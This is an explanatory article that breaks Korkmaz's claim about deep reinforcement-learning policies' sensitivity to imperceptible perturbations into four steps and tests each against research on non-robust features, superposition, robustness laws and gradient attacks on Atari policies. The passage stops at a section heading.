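# Deep neural policies' sensitivity to imperceptible features, and what it means for understanding their decisions

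## What the claim says and what it needs to be true

A deep neural policy is a neural network that maps an observation, such as a camera image or a game screen, to an action or to a score for each possible action. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error. The network acts and receives a reward, and training adjusts its weights so that later actions earn more reward. The best-known examples play video games from screen pixels. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists biotechnology and automated financial systems among the newer uses.

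An input change that a person cannot see may switch a deep neural policy's action, and a series of such changes may make the policy lose a game it would otherwise win. Korkmaz claims that this sensitivity makes it harder to understand why a policy acts as it does. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary, most of which can be introduced with one Atari game.

### How a policy plays Pong

Much of the research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012), which is built on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A game screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high with a palette of 128 colours, the joystick allows 18 actions, and the emulator runs at 60 frames a second. The software turns each game into a learning problem by using the score to set the reward, which at each step is typically the change in points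 since the last one. In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The agent gains a point when its opponent misses the ball and loses a point when it misses, so its total for a full game is between −21 and 21.

Formally, the game is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A single Pong screen does not meet this condition, because a still picture does not show which way the ball is moving. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) therefore gives its network the last four frames together, each converted to grey and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 84 × 84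 × 4 = 28,224 numbers per decision. The network does not receive the emulator's internal state, but the literature usually calls the four-frame stack "the state".

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The Atari networks get theirs from Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the network's estimate of the total future reward, discounted by γ, from taking that action now and playing well afterwards. The exact values would satisfy the Bellman equation,

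$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ any action available there. In words, the worth of an action is what it pays at once plus the discounted worth of the best follow-up. Training takes stored samples of play, compares the two sides, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. This objective puts no penalty on Q-values that swing when the pixels shift slightly.

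Once trained, the network returns one number per action. With six actions it returns six Q-values, and the policy picks the action with the largest, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in a short code listing. (During training it sometimes picks at random instead, so as to explore.)

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, a 2015 paper by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, plotted the Q-values of a Pong-playing agent as the ball approached its paddle. While the ball was still far away, every action had a value of about 0.7. A moment later "up" was still high, but "down" had fallen to −0.9 because moving down would now lose the point. The agent chooses the action with the highest value. When the ball is far away, the values are nearly tied, so a minute change in the input might switch the action, probably without losing a point. When the ball is close, a perturbation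 has to overcome a gap of perhaps 1.6 to switch the action to "down", and the switch then loses the point. A changed action and a lost reward are therefore different findings, and an experiment may report only one of them.

### Boundaries, perturbations and impact

Each four-frame stack is a point in a space of 28,224 dimensions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the policy's preferred action changes. For a network that outputs Q-values, these are the points where the two largest values tie. A perturbation is a change added to the observation the network receives. It doesn't alter the task itself, so the ball and paddles inside the emulator stay where they were.

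Researchers usually limit the size of a perturbation with a norm bound, which caps either its largest single-pixel change or its overall length (the square root of the summed squared changes). These measures can differ greatly on how much larger one perturbation is than another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 grey levels, raising all 28,224 values by one level produces a largest change of 1/255, about 0.004, and an overall length of 168/255, about 0.66. Turning one black pixel white produces a value of 1 on both measures, which makes it 255 times larger than the first perturbation by largest change but only about 1.5 times larger by overall length.

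To compare damage across games with different scoring, Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, uses a quantity called impact:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{min}}}.$$

An impact of 0 means no loss and 1 means the worst possible score. If a Pong policy normally wins 21 to nil but only plays an even game under perturbation, the impact is 0.5. If its score drops to −20.8, the impact is 41.8/42, or about 0.995. Impact measures how badly the policy plays over whole games, so it does not identify which decisions went wrong or whether a few of them caused most of the loss.

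Korkmaz also defines a high-sensitivity direction in terms of reward. Shifting the observations along it keeps them perceptually close to the originals but lowers the expected total reward below a set fraction of its normal level. The term is useful only if a random shift of the same size has little effect on reward, since otherwise the policy would just be bad at handling noise.

### Why "imperceptible" has no single measure

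Everything so far concerns pixel values, but the claim is about what people can see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) observes that most methods for crafting perturbations use a pixel norm as a proxy for human perception. This practice has little support. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks this way, half of those 27 because earlier papers had.

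Sen and colleagues then tested the proxy on people. Participants looked at a photograph, pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step, and stopped when the picture first looked different. If some pixel norm matched human vision, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at the same distance from the original, but they did not. One comparison rules out every pixel norm. Two perturbations of a cat photograph each altered 288 colour values by equal amounts, so any pixel norm is the same for both. People noticed the one around the cat's eyes at a median strength of 37 and the one scattered over the picture at 62. The sample was small (42 attentive participants and three photographs), but the result is plausible because people tend to look at eyes.

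A norm can overstate or understate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift changes many pixel values but looks almost the same to a person. Removing a few important edges can be a small change by the norm but obvious to the eye. In Pong, erasing the ball would alter only a handful of pixels.

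The main alternative is a perceptual distance called LPIPS, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It runs both images through a network trained on pictures and compares the internal activations instead of the pixels:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2 .$$

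At each layer $l$, the method normalises the activations $\hat y$, weights the channels by $w_l$, takes the squared difference at every position, and averages over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions. It then sums the results across layers. Zhang and colleagues compared such distances with the choices of people who saw a small photographic patch and two distorted copies and picked the copy closer to the original. Human judges agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Distances from three standard image networks matched the human choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for plain pixel distance and 50% for guessing. The best network therefore closed about half the gap between pixel distance and human consistency.

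Even if LPIPS ranks images as people do, that does not show that a difference is imperceptible. Showing that requires a threshold below which nobody sees a difference, and good ranking does not supply one. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) found LPIPS a good stand-in for human annotators on two matching tasks, which test ranking. Sen and colleagues tested something different, and found that neither pixel norms nor distance in a deep network's representation fit what their participants noticed. Zhang and colleagues worked with photographs, so their results may not carry over to blocky game screens.

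Korkmaz judges whether a change is "imperceptible" by LPIPS for one group of changes (blur, rotation, brightness and the like) and by small pixel norms for perturbations that an optimiser computes from the network. The two standards can give opposite results. In the 2023 results for Pong, an optimised perturbation that aims for the smallest pixel change had an LPIPS distance of 0.61, against 0.014 for a slight change of perspective, and both had an impact above 0.99. The change of perspective was closer to the original by LPIPS in all five games compared. But the brightness change that Korkmaz applied to Pong multiplies every pixel value by 1.7 and then adds 40. Someone comparing the original and altered screens side by side would very likely notice that, but they would not notice any difference in the game, because the ball and paddles have not moved.

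"People cannot see it" can mean that a change is invisible, or that it is visible but irrelevant to the task. Sensitivity to either kind of change is a problem for a policy, but only the invisible kind strictly fits Korkmaz's wording.

### The claim in four steps

The 2024 claim is that the boundaries between a trained policy's actions are so convoluted that features nobody can see may change its decision, which makes it hard to know how the policy decides and where its abilities end. Korkmaz calls the concern "an obstruction to understanding the reasoning made by deep neural policies". This is weaker than saying that understanding is impossible, and the paper's method for mapping the sensitive features would make little sense if it were.

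The abstract states the claim in two sentences and does not lay out an argument. To be true it seems to need four things:

1. Policies respond to changes that people cannot see (the sensitivity step).
2. Those changes act on features that the policy learned to use (the learned-feature step).
3. Explanations in terms of visible objects therefore miss part of what decides the action (the explanation step).
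4. Good behaviour on tested states guarantees little about nearby ones (the guarantee step).

The sensitivity step is the most directly testable, but its strength depends on how visibility is measured, whether the action or the reward changed, and how much effect a random perturbation of the same size has.

The learned-feature step goes beyond the claim that the network is sensitive. A network with 28,224 inputs could be sensitive just because many tiny effects add up, without having learned anything useful from the pixel patterns involved. Korkmaz holds that the sensitive directions reflect non-robust features, meaning input patterns that help to predict the right output in training but that a very small perturbation can reverse. An earlier Korkmaz paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), presents this as a hypothesis to which its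 results "lend credence".

Most of the doubt concerns the explanation step. Suppose someone explains a move in Pong by saying that the paddle went up because the ball was high. An invisible perturbation then makes the paddle go down. The policy may have been relying on a faint pixel pattern all along, in which case the explanation left something out. Or the perturbation may have corrupted the network's internal estimate of the ball's position, and the policy responded to that estimate as the explanation would predict. In that case the explanation still holds, with the added warning that the network can misread the ball's position. Sensitivity alone does not show which of these happened. To find out, one must test whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly predicts how the decision changes when the factors it cites change.

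In the 2024 paper, Korkmaz asks what reasoning lies behind these policies' decisions, then measures their sensitivity in four Atari games by finding which input directions most disturb the decisions and how those directions shift under perturbation and different kinds of training. Korkmaz never takes an explanation of a decision and tests whether it fails. Korkmaz therefore asserts the explanation step, which is plausible but has no direct support from the paper's experiments.

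The guarantee step rests partly on counting. Mnih and colleagues evaluated their 2015 policies on 30 episodes per game, each lasting up to five minutes, with a decision every fourth frame. That gives at most 135,000 decisions per game. A single input has up to $3^{28{,}224}$ neighbours, a number with more than 13,000 digits, if each of its values may change by at most one grey level. No test run can sample more than a tiny fraction of these. Most of them may well be harmless, but a good average score does not show how the policy behaves on the worst of them, and the sensitivity step, if true, gives a reason to worry about those.

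Some of the four steps could fail while others hold. If the sensitivity turned out to be an accident of high dimension, the guarantee step would still hold, because an accidental failure is still a failure. But the explanation step would be much weaker, because an explanation of ordinary decisions doesn't need to mention a pattern that plays no part in them.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. Theory bears on the learned-feature step by showing when training favors reliance on patterns that a tiny change can reverse. Transfer experiments, which reuse one sensitive direction on other states, games or networks, also bear on this step, since a quirk of one network should not carry over to another. Experiments that perturb the input of trained policies test the sensitivity step, and sensitivity maps add detail by showing which pixels a decision is most sensitive to. Training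 interventions bear on both steps because they show whether a different training objective removes the sensitivity or only moves it elsewhere. Only tests of explanations bear directly on the explanation step. Formal proofs address the guarantee step and, when they succeed, cover every input within a norm bound instead of only a sample.

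## Theory: why a policy comes to depend on features people cannot see

A policy with 28,224 inputs can be sensitive to invisible changes even if it has learned nothing from them. The simplest case is a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that the gap between the Q-values of "up" and "down" in Pong is such a score, that every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Moving every input by one grey level, each in the direction that lowers the score, shifts the score by

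$$28{,}224 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 1.11.$$

If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{28{,}224} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.0066.$$

The aligned change typically has 168 times the effect of random noise of the same size, where 168 is the square root of the number of inputs. Random noise would typically have to move every pixel by 168 grey levels to have the same effect, which would ruin the picture.

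Erasing the ball shifts the score less than the aligned change does, because the ball is small. If it covers four pixels in each of the four frames, removing it shifts the score by at most 16 × 0.01 = 0.16. The aligned change, which nobody can see, would therefore shift the score about seven times as much.

The weights are invented, but the ratio of 168 holds for weights of any size as long as they all have the same magnitude, and it shrinks if a few weights dominate. It also holds for weights drawn at random before any training. So if an invisible perturbation switches a policy's action, that alone is no evidence that the policy learned to use an invisible pattern.

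### A proposition about linear policies

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* contains a formal version of this argument. Each action $a$ has a weight vector $w_a$, and the policy picks the action for which the inner product $\langle w_a, s\rangle$ with the state $s$ is largest. The proposition makes four assumptions:

- No two weight vectors are too similar. The inner product of any two is below $\alpha$ times the smaller of their squared lengths, for some $\alpha$ below 1.
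- The lengths of the vectors differ by at most a constant factor.
- Some set of states supplies a significant share of the total reward. In these states the best action earns 1, and in many of them a particular action $b$ earns 0.
- In these states the best action's score beats every other score by more than $c$ and less than $d$.

The conclusion is that $w_b$ is a high-sensitivity direction.

The proof adds $\epsilon w_b$ to the state. This raises the score of $b$ by $\epsilon\lVert w_b\rVert^2$ and the score of any other action by at most $\alpha$ times that amount. With $\epsilon = 2d/\big((1-\alpha)\lVert w_b\rVert^2\big)$, action $b$ gains at least $2d$ on every other action. That is more than the gap it had to close, so the policy takes $b$ in all these states. A random step of the same length changes each score less, by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ inputs, because a random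 vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The chance that such a step closes even the smaller gap $c$ falls exponentially as $n$ grows.

The proposition does not show that the harmful step is invisible. The step has length $2d/\big((1-\alpha)\lVert w_b\rVert\big)$, which is small only if the weights are large compared with the gap between scores. With weights of 0.01, almost uncorrelated weight vectors and a gap of up to 1.6, the step is about three grey levels per pixel. With weights of 0.001, it is about 29, which anyone would notice. The proof covers only linear policies, but Korkmaz considers it plausible that deep policies behave the same way, since a few special directions would still be nearly perpendicular to a random one.

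### What non-convexity adds

In the abstract of the 2024 paper, Korkmaz attributes the sensitivity to "highly non-convex and complex deep neural manifolds", but sensitivity does not require non-convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In a linear policy, the inputs that lead to a given action always form a convex set, because the boundary between any two actions is flat. Many input dimensions and weights that are not too small are enough to make such a policy extremely sensitive.

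Deep policies are not linear, but they may be simpler than the abstract suggests. Many are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted the regions that trained policies pass through in four simulated movement tasks. In their main example, the number of region crossings along the final policy's path rose by only about 50% during training, although one might expect training to divide the space finely wherever the policy spends its time. Their networks had at most 192 hidden neurons and did not take pixels as input, so an Atari policy could differ. Region borders are also different from decision boundaries, which can bend only where they meet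 a region border.

In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues describe the decision boundaries of image classifiers in two-dimensional slices through the input space. Near an image, the boundary is sharply curved in some slices and almost flat in others. In slices along random directions it is usually far away, which makes the classifier resistant to random noise. Linear classifiers share this resistance, which the researchers take as a sign that networks have simple boundaries close to their data.

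Non-convexity matters more for understanding a policy than for making it sensitive. In a linear policy, the direction that most favours one action over another is the difference between their weight vectors, and it is the same in every state. Six actions make 15 pairs, so someone could list and inspect every sensitive direction, although the policy would still be fragile. When the boundaries between actions are curved, the sensitive direction may change from state to state, and the policy may switch to another action and back again between two similar screens. What someone learns about one screen may then not apply to the next. The worst perturbation also becomes much harder to find, which is one reason proofs about deep policies are difficult.

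The same 2024 paper says that sensitive directions shared across games reveal "an underlying approximately linear structure" in deep policies. This is compatible with the abstract if policies are roughly linear around the states they visit and convoluted elsewhere. But the two descriptions have opposite implications for the main claim, because the closer a policy is to linear, the fewer directions it takes to describe its sensitivity, and the less that sensitivity makes its decisions hard to understand.

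### Useful features that a small change can reverse

The case that networks learn to rely on invisible patterns comes mainly from image classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small perturbation chosen to make a network err. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

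$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma$ above 0, if it still agrees after the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma$, even zero. The linear score from Pong shows how this happens. If $f$ has weights of size 0.01, a change of one grey level per input can lower $y\cdot f(x)$ by 1.11. Because of how $f$ is scaled, its usefulness can't exceed 1, so even a perfectly predictive feature of this kind would drop to −0.11 and indicate the wrong class on average.

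Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple model, in which each class follows a normal distribution, that shows why training would favour such features. Suppose an image has two independent measurements. The visible one averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint one averages only +0.02 or −0.02, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so it separates the classes better. The best classifier adds the visible measurement to 200 times the faint one and is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the visible measurement alone. For a typical image of the first class, the combined score is 5. Lowering the faint measurement by 0.04 reduces the score to −3, so the classifier picks the wrong class. Training only for accuracy therefore produces a classifier that a tiny change can fool.

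To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a target class for each photograph and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the photograph to that class. They then relabelled the photograph with the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

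On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on the original data reached 95.3% accuracy. Networks trained on the relabelled pictures reached 63.3% when the target classes were random and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. Guessing would give 10%. On a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection, the corresponding figures were 96.6%, 87.9% and 64.4%.

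The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible content would call every real dog a cat and do worse than guessing. The new network must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, so the effect is real, though its size varies.

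A second experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated photographs until each produced similar activations to a given training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave each altered picture that training image's label. Only features that the adversarially trained network uses should then predict the label. A new network trained on these pictures in the standard way was substantially more robust than usual. When they made the pictures with a standard network instead, as a control, the new network had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

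Researchers dispute how far this second result goes. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the network trained on the filtered pictures kept 42.2% accuracy under perturbations of up to 3/255 per pixel, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) takes the failure of such filtered datasets as a sign that non-robust features are not the only source of vulnerability. But Crawford and colleagues found that successful attacks on the network trained on filtered pictures mostly worked through non-robust features, which it had apparently learned from pictures meant to exclude them. If that is right, the gap is better evidence that these features are hard to filter out than that vulnerability has a second cause.

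*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* raises another objection that matters more for policies. It tested non-robust features across four kinds of learning and found them largely useless outside the supervised training that produced them, while robust features stayed useful. It calls the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one kind of learning. Reinforcement learning differs from all four, so a result about labelled photographs may not hold for a policy that plays Pong.

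Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Korkmaz draws a closely similar conclusion for policies. The argument holds only if these features influence decisions on ordinary inputs as well as perturbed ones. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that networks can learn from such features alone and suggest that standard networks do use them, but they do not measure how much any single decision depends on them.

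### Sensitivity that uses no feature

Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that adversarial examples may also have other causes. Crawford and colleagues tried to count the examples that do have other causes. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights. If a perturbation made for the first network also moves the copies' average output about as far as a real change of class would, it probably alters a feature that all of them learned. If the copies' output barely changes, the perturbation exploits a quirk of the first network, and they call it an adversarial bug.

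The table gives results for CIFAR-10. A successful attack counts as a bug if it moved the copies less than 5% as far as a real change of class would. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which penalises a network if small changes to its weights can raise its error steeply.

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy left, standard training | Bugs among successful attacks, standard training | Bugs among successful attacks, sharpness-aware training |
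|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

About half of the successful attacks at one grey level were bugs, but almost none were at eight. So sensitivity is less closely linked to learned features when the standard for "imperceptible" is stricter. The 5% cutoff is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum, but the trend is the same at the other two cutoffs they report.

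Two further tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples designed not to change the copies' predictions, then flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them slightly. The attacked network returned to the correct class for 85.7% of them, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their false class 95.1% of the time. Repeating the mislabelled-dataset experiment with these bugs gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

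Bugs also occurred where the network's error changes sharply with the input. Sharpness-aware training removed most of them for perturbations of one grey level, but the average perturbation needed to alter a feature stayed at 0.013 per pixel, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Curvature therefore seems to cause some of the sensitivity, and it matters most for the smallest perturbations.

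The method would misclassify a useful feature that only one of the copies happened to learn. Crawford and colleagues warn that the method may fail where repeated training runs differ a lot in performance. Reinforcement learning runs often differ this way, so applying the method to policies would need care.

### Features that share neurons

A third explanation is that perturbations work through interference between features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features use overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps rarely cause trouble because few features are active on any ordinary input. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once, and the small effects add up inside the network as they do in the linear score. If 80 features each overlap with a "ball is high" feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the network's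 reading for "ball is high" by 80 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the models they compared that were trained without it. They could control either superposition or vulnerability and measure the effect on the other, which is good evidence of cause and effect in these models.

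They could not do this in ResNet18, a real image network, because nobody knows how to set or directly measure superposition there. Instead, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to split the activations into separate features and rebuild them. It worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last stage, adversarial examples from a strong attack also activated 351 of the autoencoder's features, compared with 126 for ordinary images. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that untested confounds limit what we can infer about interference from such a proxy. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports experiments in small models and image transformers, and claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that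 it is necessary. Superposition is probably one cause of vulnerability in real networks, but there is no good estimate of how much it contributes.

The three accounts have different implications for the explanation that the paddle went up because the ball was high. If the policy normally uses a non-robust feature to choose the move, the explanation is incomplete. Under superposition, it may still be right about the ordinary game, because the perturbation only made the policy misread the ball's position. The explanation would also hold if the sensitivity came from a bug, since a bug plays no role in normal play. Korkmaz's explanation step therefore requires policies to use non-robust features in normal play, but much of the sensitivity may come from superposition or bugs.

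### A limit from high-dimensional geometry

Some sensitivity may be unavoidable for a network of limited size, whatever features it learns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. Take a function with $p$ adjustable parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples, each with $d$ inputs. Up to logarithmic factors and a term for how closely it fits,

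$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$. The theorem assumes that the labels are noisy, that the function fits them with error below the noise level, and that the parameters are not enormous. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs.

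The proof works by counting functions. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant on most inputs, so it can rarely produce both values. The chance that one such function, fixed in advance, fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ functions that differ meaningfully, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging gives the bound.

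Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Because the images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, they guess an effective dimension of 15 to 150. The law then requires one to ten million parameters, and in the experiments robust accuracy appeared somewhere between 200,000 and three million. They call the comparison highly speculative. The result also depends on what is assumed about the inputs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any bounded distribution of inputs and get a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. This bound does not grow with the dimension, so it only weakly constrains networks with more parameters than examples.

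The law is at most suggestive for policies, because it requires independent examples with fixed labels, and a policy in training has neither. It also limits only the function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with a tiny average slope and still be very steep at rare points. That supports the guarantee step, because tests on ordinary states could easily miss such points. But the law doesn't show whether a policy is sensitive at the states it normally visits, or what it has learned there.

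### What changes in reinforcement learning

The evidence on features, bugs and superposition comes from networks that learn from a fixed set of examples, whereas a policy learns from states that its own actions lead to. If a game-playing policy always returns the ball from the same part of the screen, faint details of those screens may coincide with the right action just because the policy keeps producing them. These details would be useful on the policy's own data but might be worthless once it plays differently. Reinforcement learning could therefore create non-robust features that no fixed dataset contains, though this is a conjecture.

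The damage is also harder to interpret because the policy's actions affect what it sees next, so a perturbation that directly changes only a few actions can cause a large loss of reward. A wrong move in Pong changes every later screen, whereas misclassifying one photograph doesn't affect the next. The changed actions may take the policy into states it rarely met in training, where it would play badly even without the perturbation.

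The definition of a useful feature also requires a correct label, and reinforcement learning doesn't provide labels for the right action. The natural substitute is the training target from the Bellman equation, but the network's own estimates make up part of that target. A pattern may therefore predict the target only because the network already responds to the pattern, rather than because the pattern predicts future reward.

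*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* identifies features from the policy's actions because it has no labels to use. If one perturbation pushes a policy towards the same action in many different states, Korkmaz counts that as evidence of a non-robust feature that the policy uses to choose that action. The absence of such a shift doesn't rule out a feature, since the same feature may lead to different actions in different states. Even a clear shift is weak evidence, because the paper's own proposition predicts that adding $w_b$ makes a linear policy take action $b$ in every state the proposition covers, and the proof holds whether or not training made $w_b$ useful.

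A version of the mislabelled-dataset experiment could distinguish between the two possibilities. An experimenter would perturb each game screen until the policy preferred another action, label the perturbed screen with that action, and train a new network to predict the labels. If the new network then scored well above a random player on the unaltered game, the perturbations would have to contain information about good play.

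## Experiments that change the input of trained policies

In 2017, two groups took trained game-playing policies and changed only the network's input. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. DQN is the Q-value method of Mnih and colleagues, while TRPO and A3C train a network that gives each action a probability. All the policies received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

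Changing each input by at most 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. One grey level is about 0.004 on this scale, so rounding the perturbed frame to an ordinary 8-bit image gives back the original. The change is therefore invisible by a very strict standard, but nobody could cause this failure by altering the game or its display, because the perturbation has to be added after the software converts the pixels to decimals. DQN policies were the most sensitive, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

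### Finding the worst perturbation

These perturbations come from the network's own gradient. The experimenter defines a loss $J$, a number that is low when the policy puts nearly all its weight on its preferred action and rises as the weight moves elsewhere. Backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to find how the loss depends on each weight, can also find how it depends on each input. For an Atari policy this gives 28,224 numbers, each the rate at which the loss rises as one input gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues took from image classification, then moves every input by the full allowance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

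$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J\right).$$

A DQN policy always chooses the action with the largest Q-value. An infinitesimal change of input almost never affects this choice, so the gradient of the choice with respect to the input is nearly always zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities to calculate the perturbation, but the policy still acted on the largest Q-value.

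FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the norm bound only if the network is linear. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input changes, so a single step may understate the sensitivity. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls the input back whenever it moves beyond the bound.

An FGSM perturbation that halves the score is evidence of a special direction only if random noise of the same size lowers the score much less. In the linear calculation, the aligned perturbation has 168 times the effect of noise if all 28,224 inputs matter equally, but the same effect as noise if only one input matters.

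Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, made this comparison with an A3C policy for Pong that received frames of 42 by 42 pixels. FGSM succeeded with changes of 0.001 per pixel. Random noise of up to 0.02, 20 times that size, did little harm, though noise of up to 0.05 severely degraded play. This is a more demanding control than noise of equal size. However, Kos and Song drew the noise between zero and the limit, so it also brightened the picture, by about six grey levels on average at the 0.05 setting, which may explain some of the harm at that setting.

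The gap is convincing evidence that direction matters, but a learned pattern is not necessary to explain it. With 1,764 inputs, the linear calculation allows a ratio of up to 42, so many small aligned effects could add up to a gap of this size.

Kos and Song also varied the timing of the perturbations. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, was not very effective. Perturbing about 120 frames chosen because the policy's estimate of future reward was high did far more damage. This fits the Q-values that Mnih and colleagues plotted for Pong, where a wrong move loses a point only when the ball is close. The policy seems to recover from most isolated errors at other times. Calculating a perturbation on every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as calculating a new one for each frame, so the perturbation's effect did not depend on the exact details of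 one screen.

Finally, Kos and Song plotted the policy's action across a two-dimensional slice of input space around one Pong frame, with the FGSM direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. The plot was fragmented, even after they grouped the six joystick actions by their three effects on the paddle. This resembles the convoluted boundaries in Korkmaz's 2024 claim. But an A3C policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, and Kos and Song coloured each point by the most common of seven draws. Where two actions are nearly equally likely, this would produce a speckled plot even if the probabilities changed smoothly.

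### Ordinary image changes in five games

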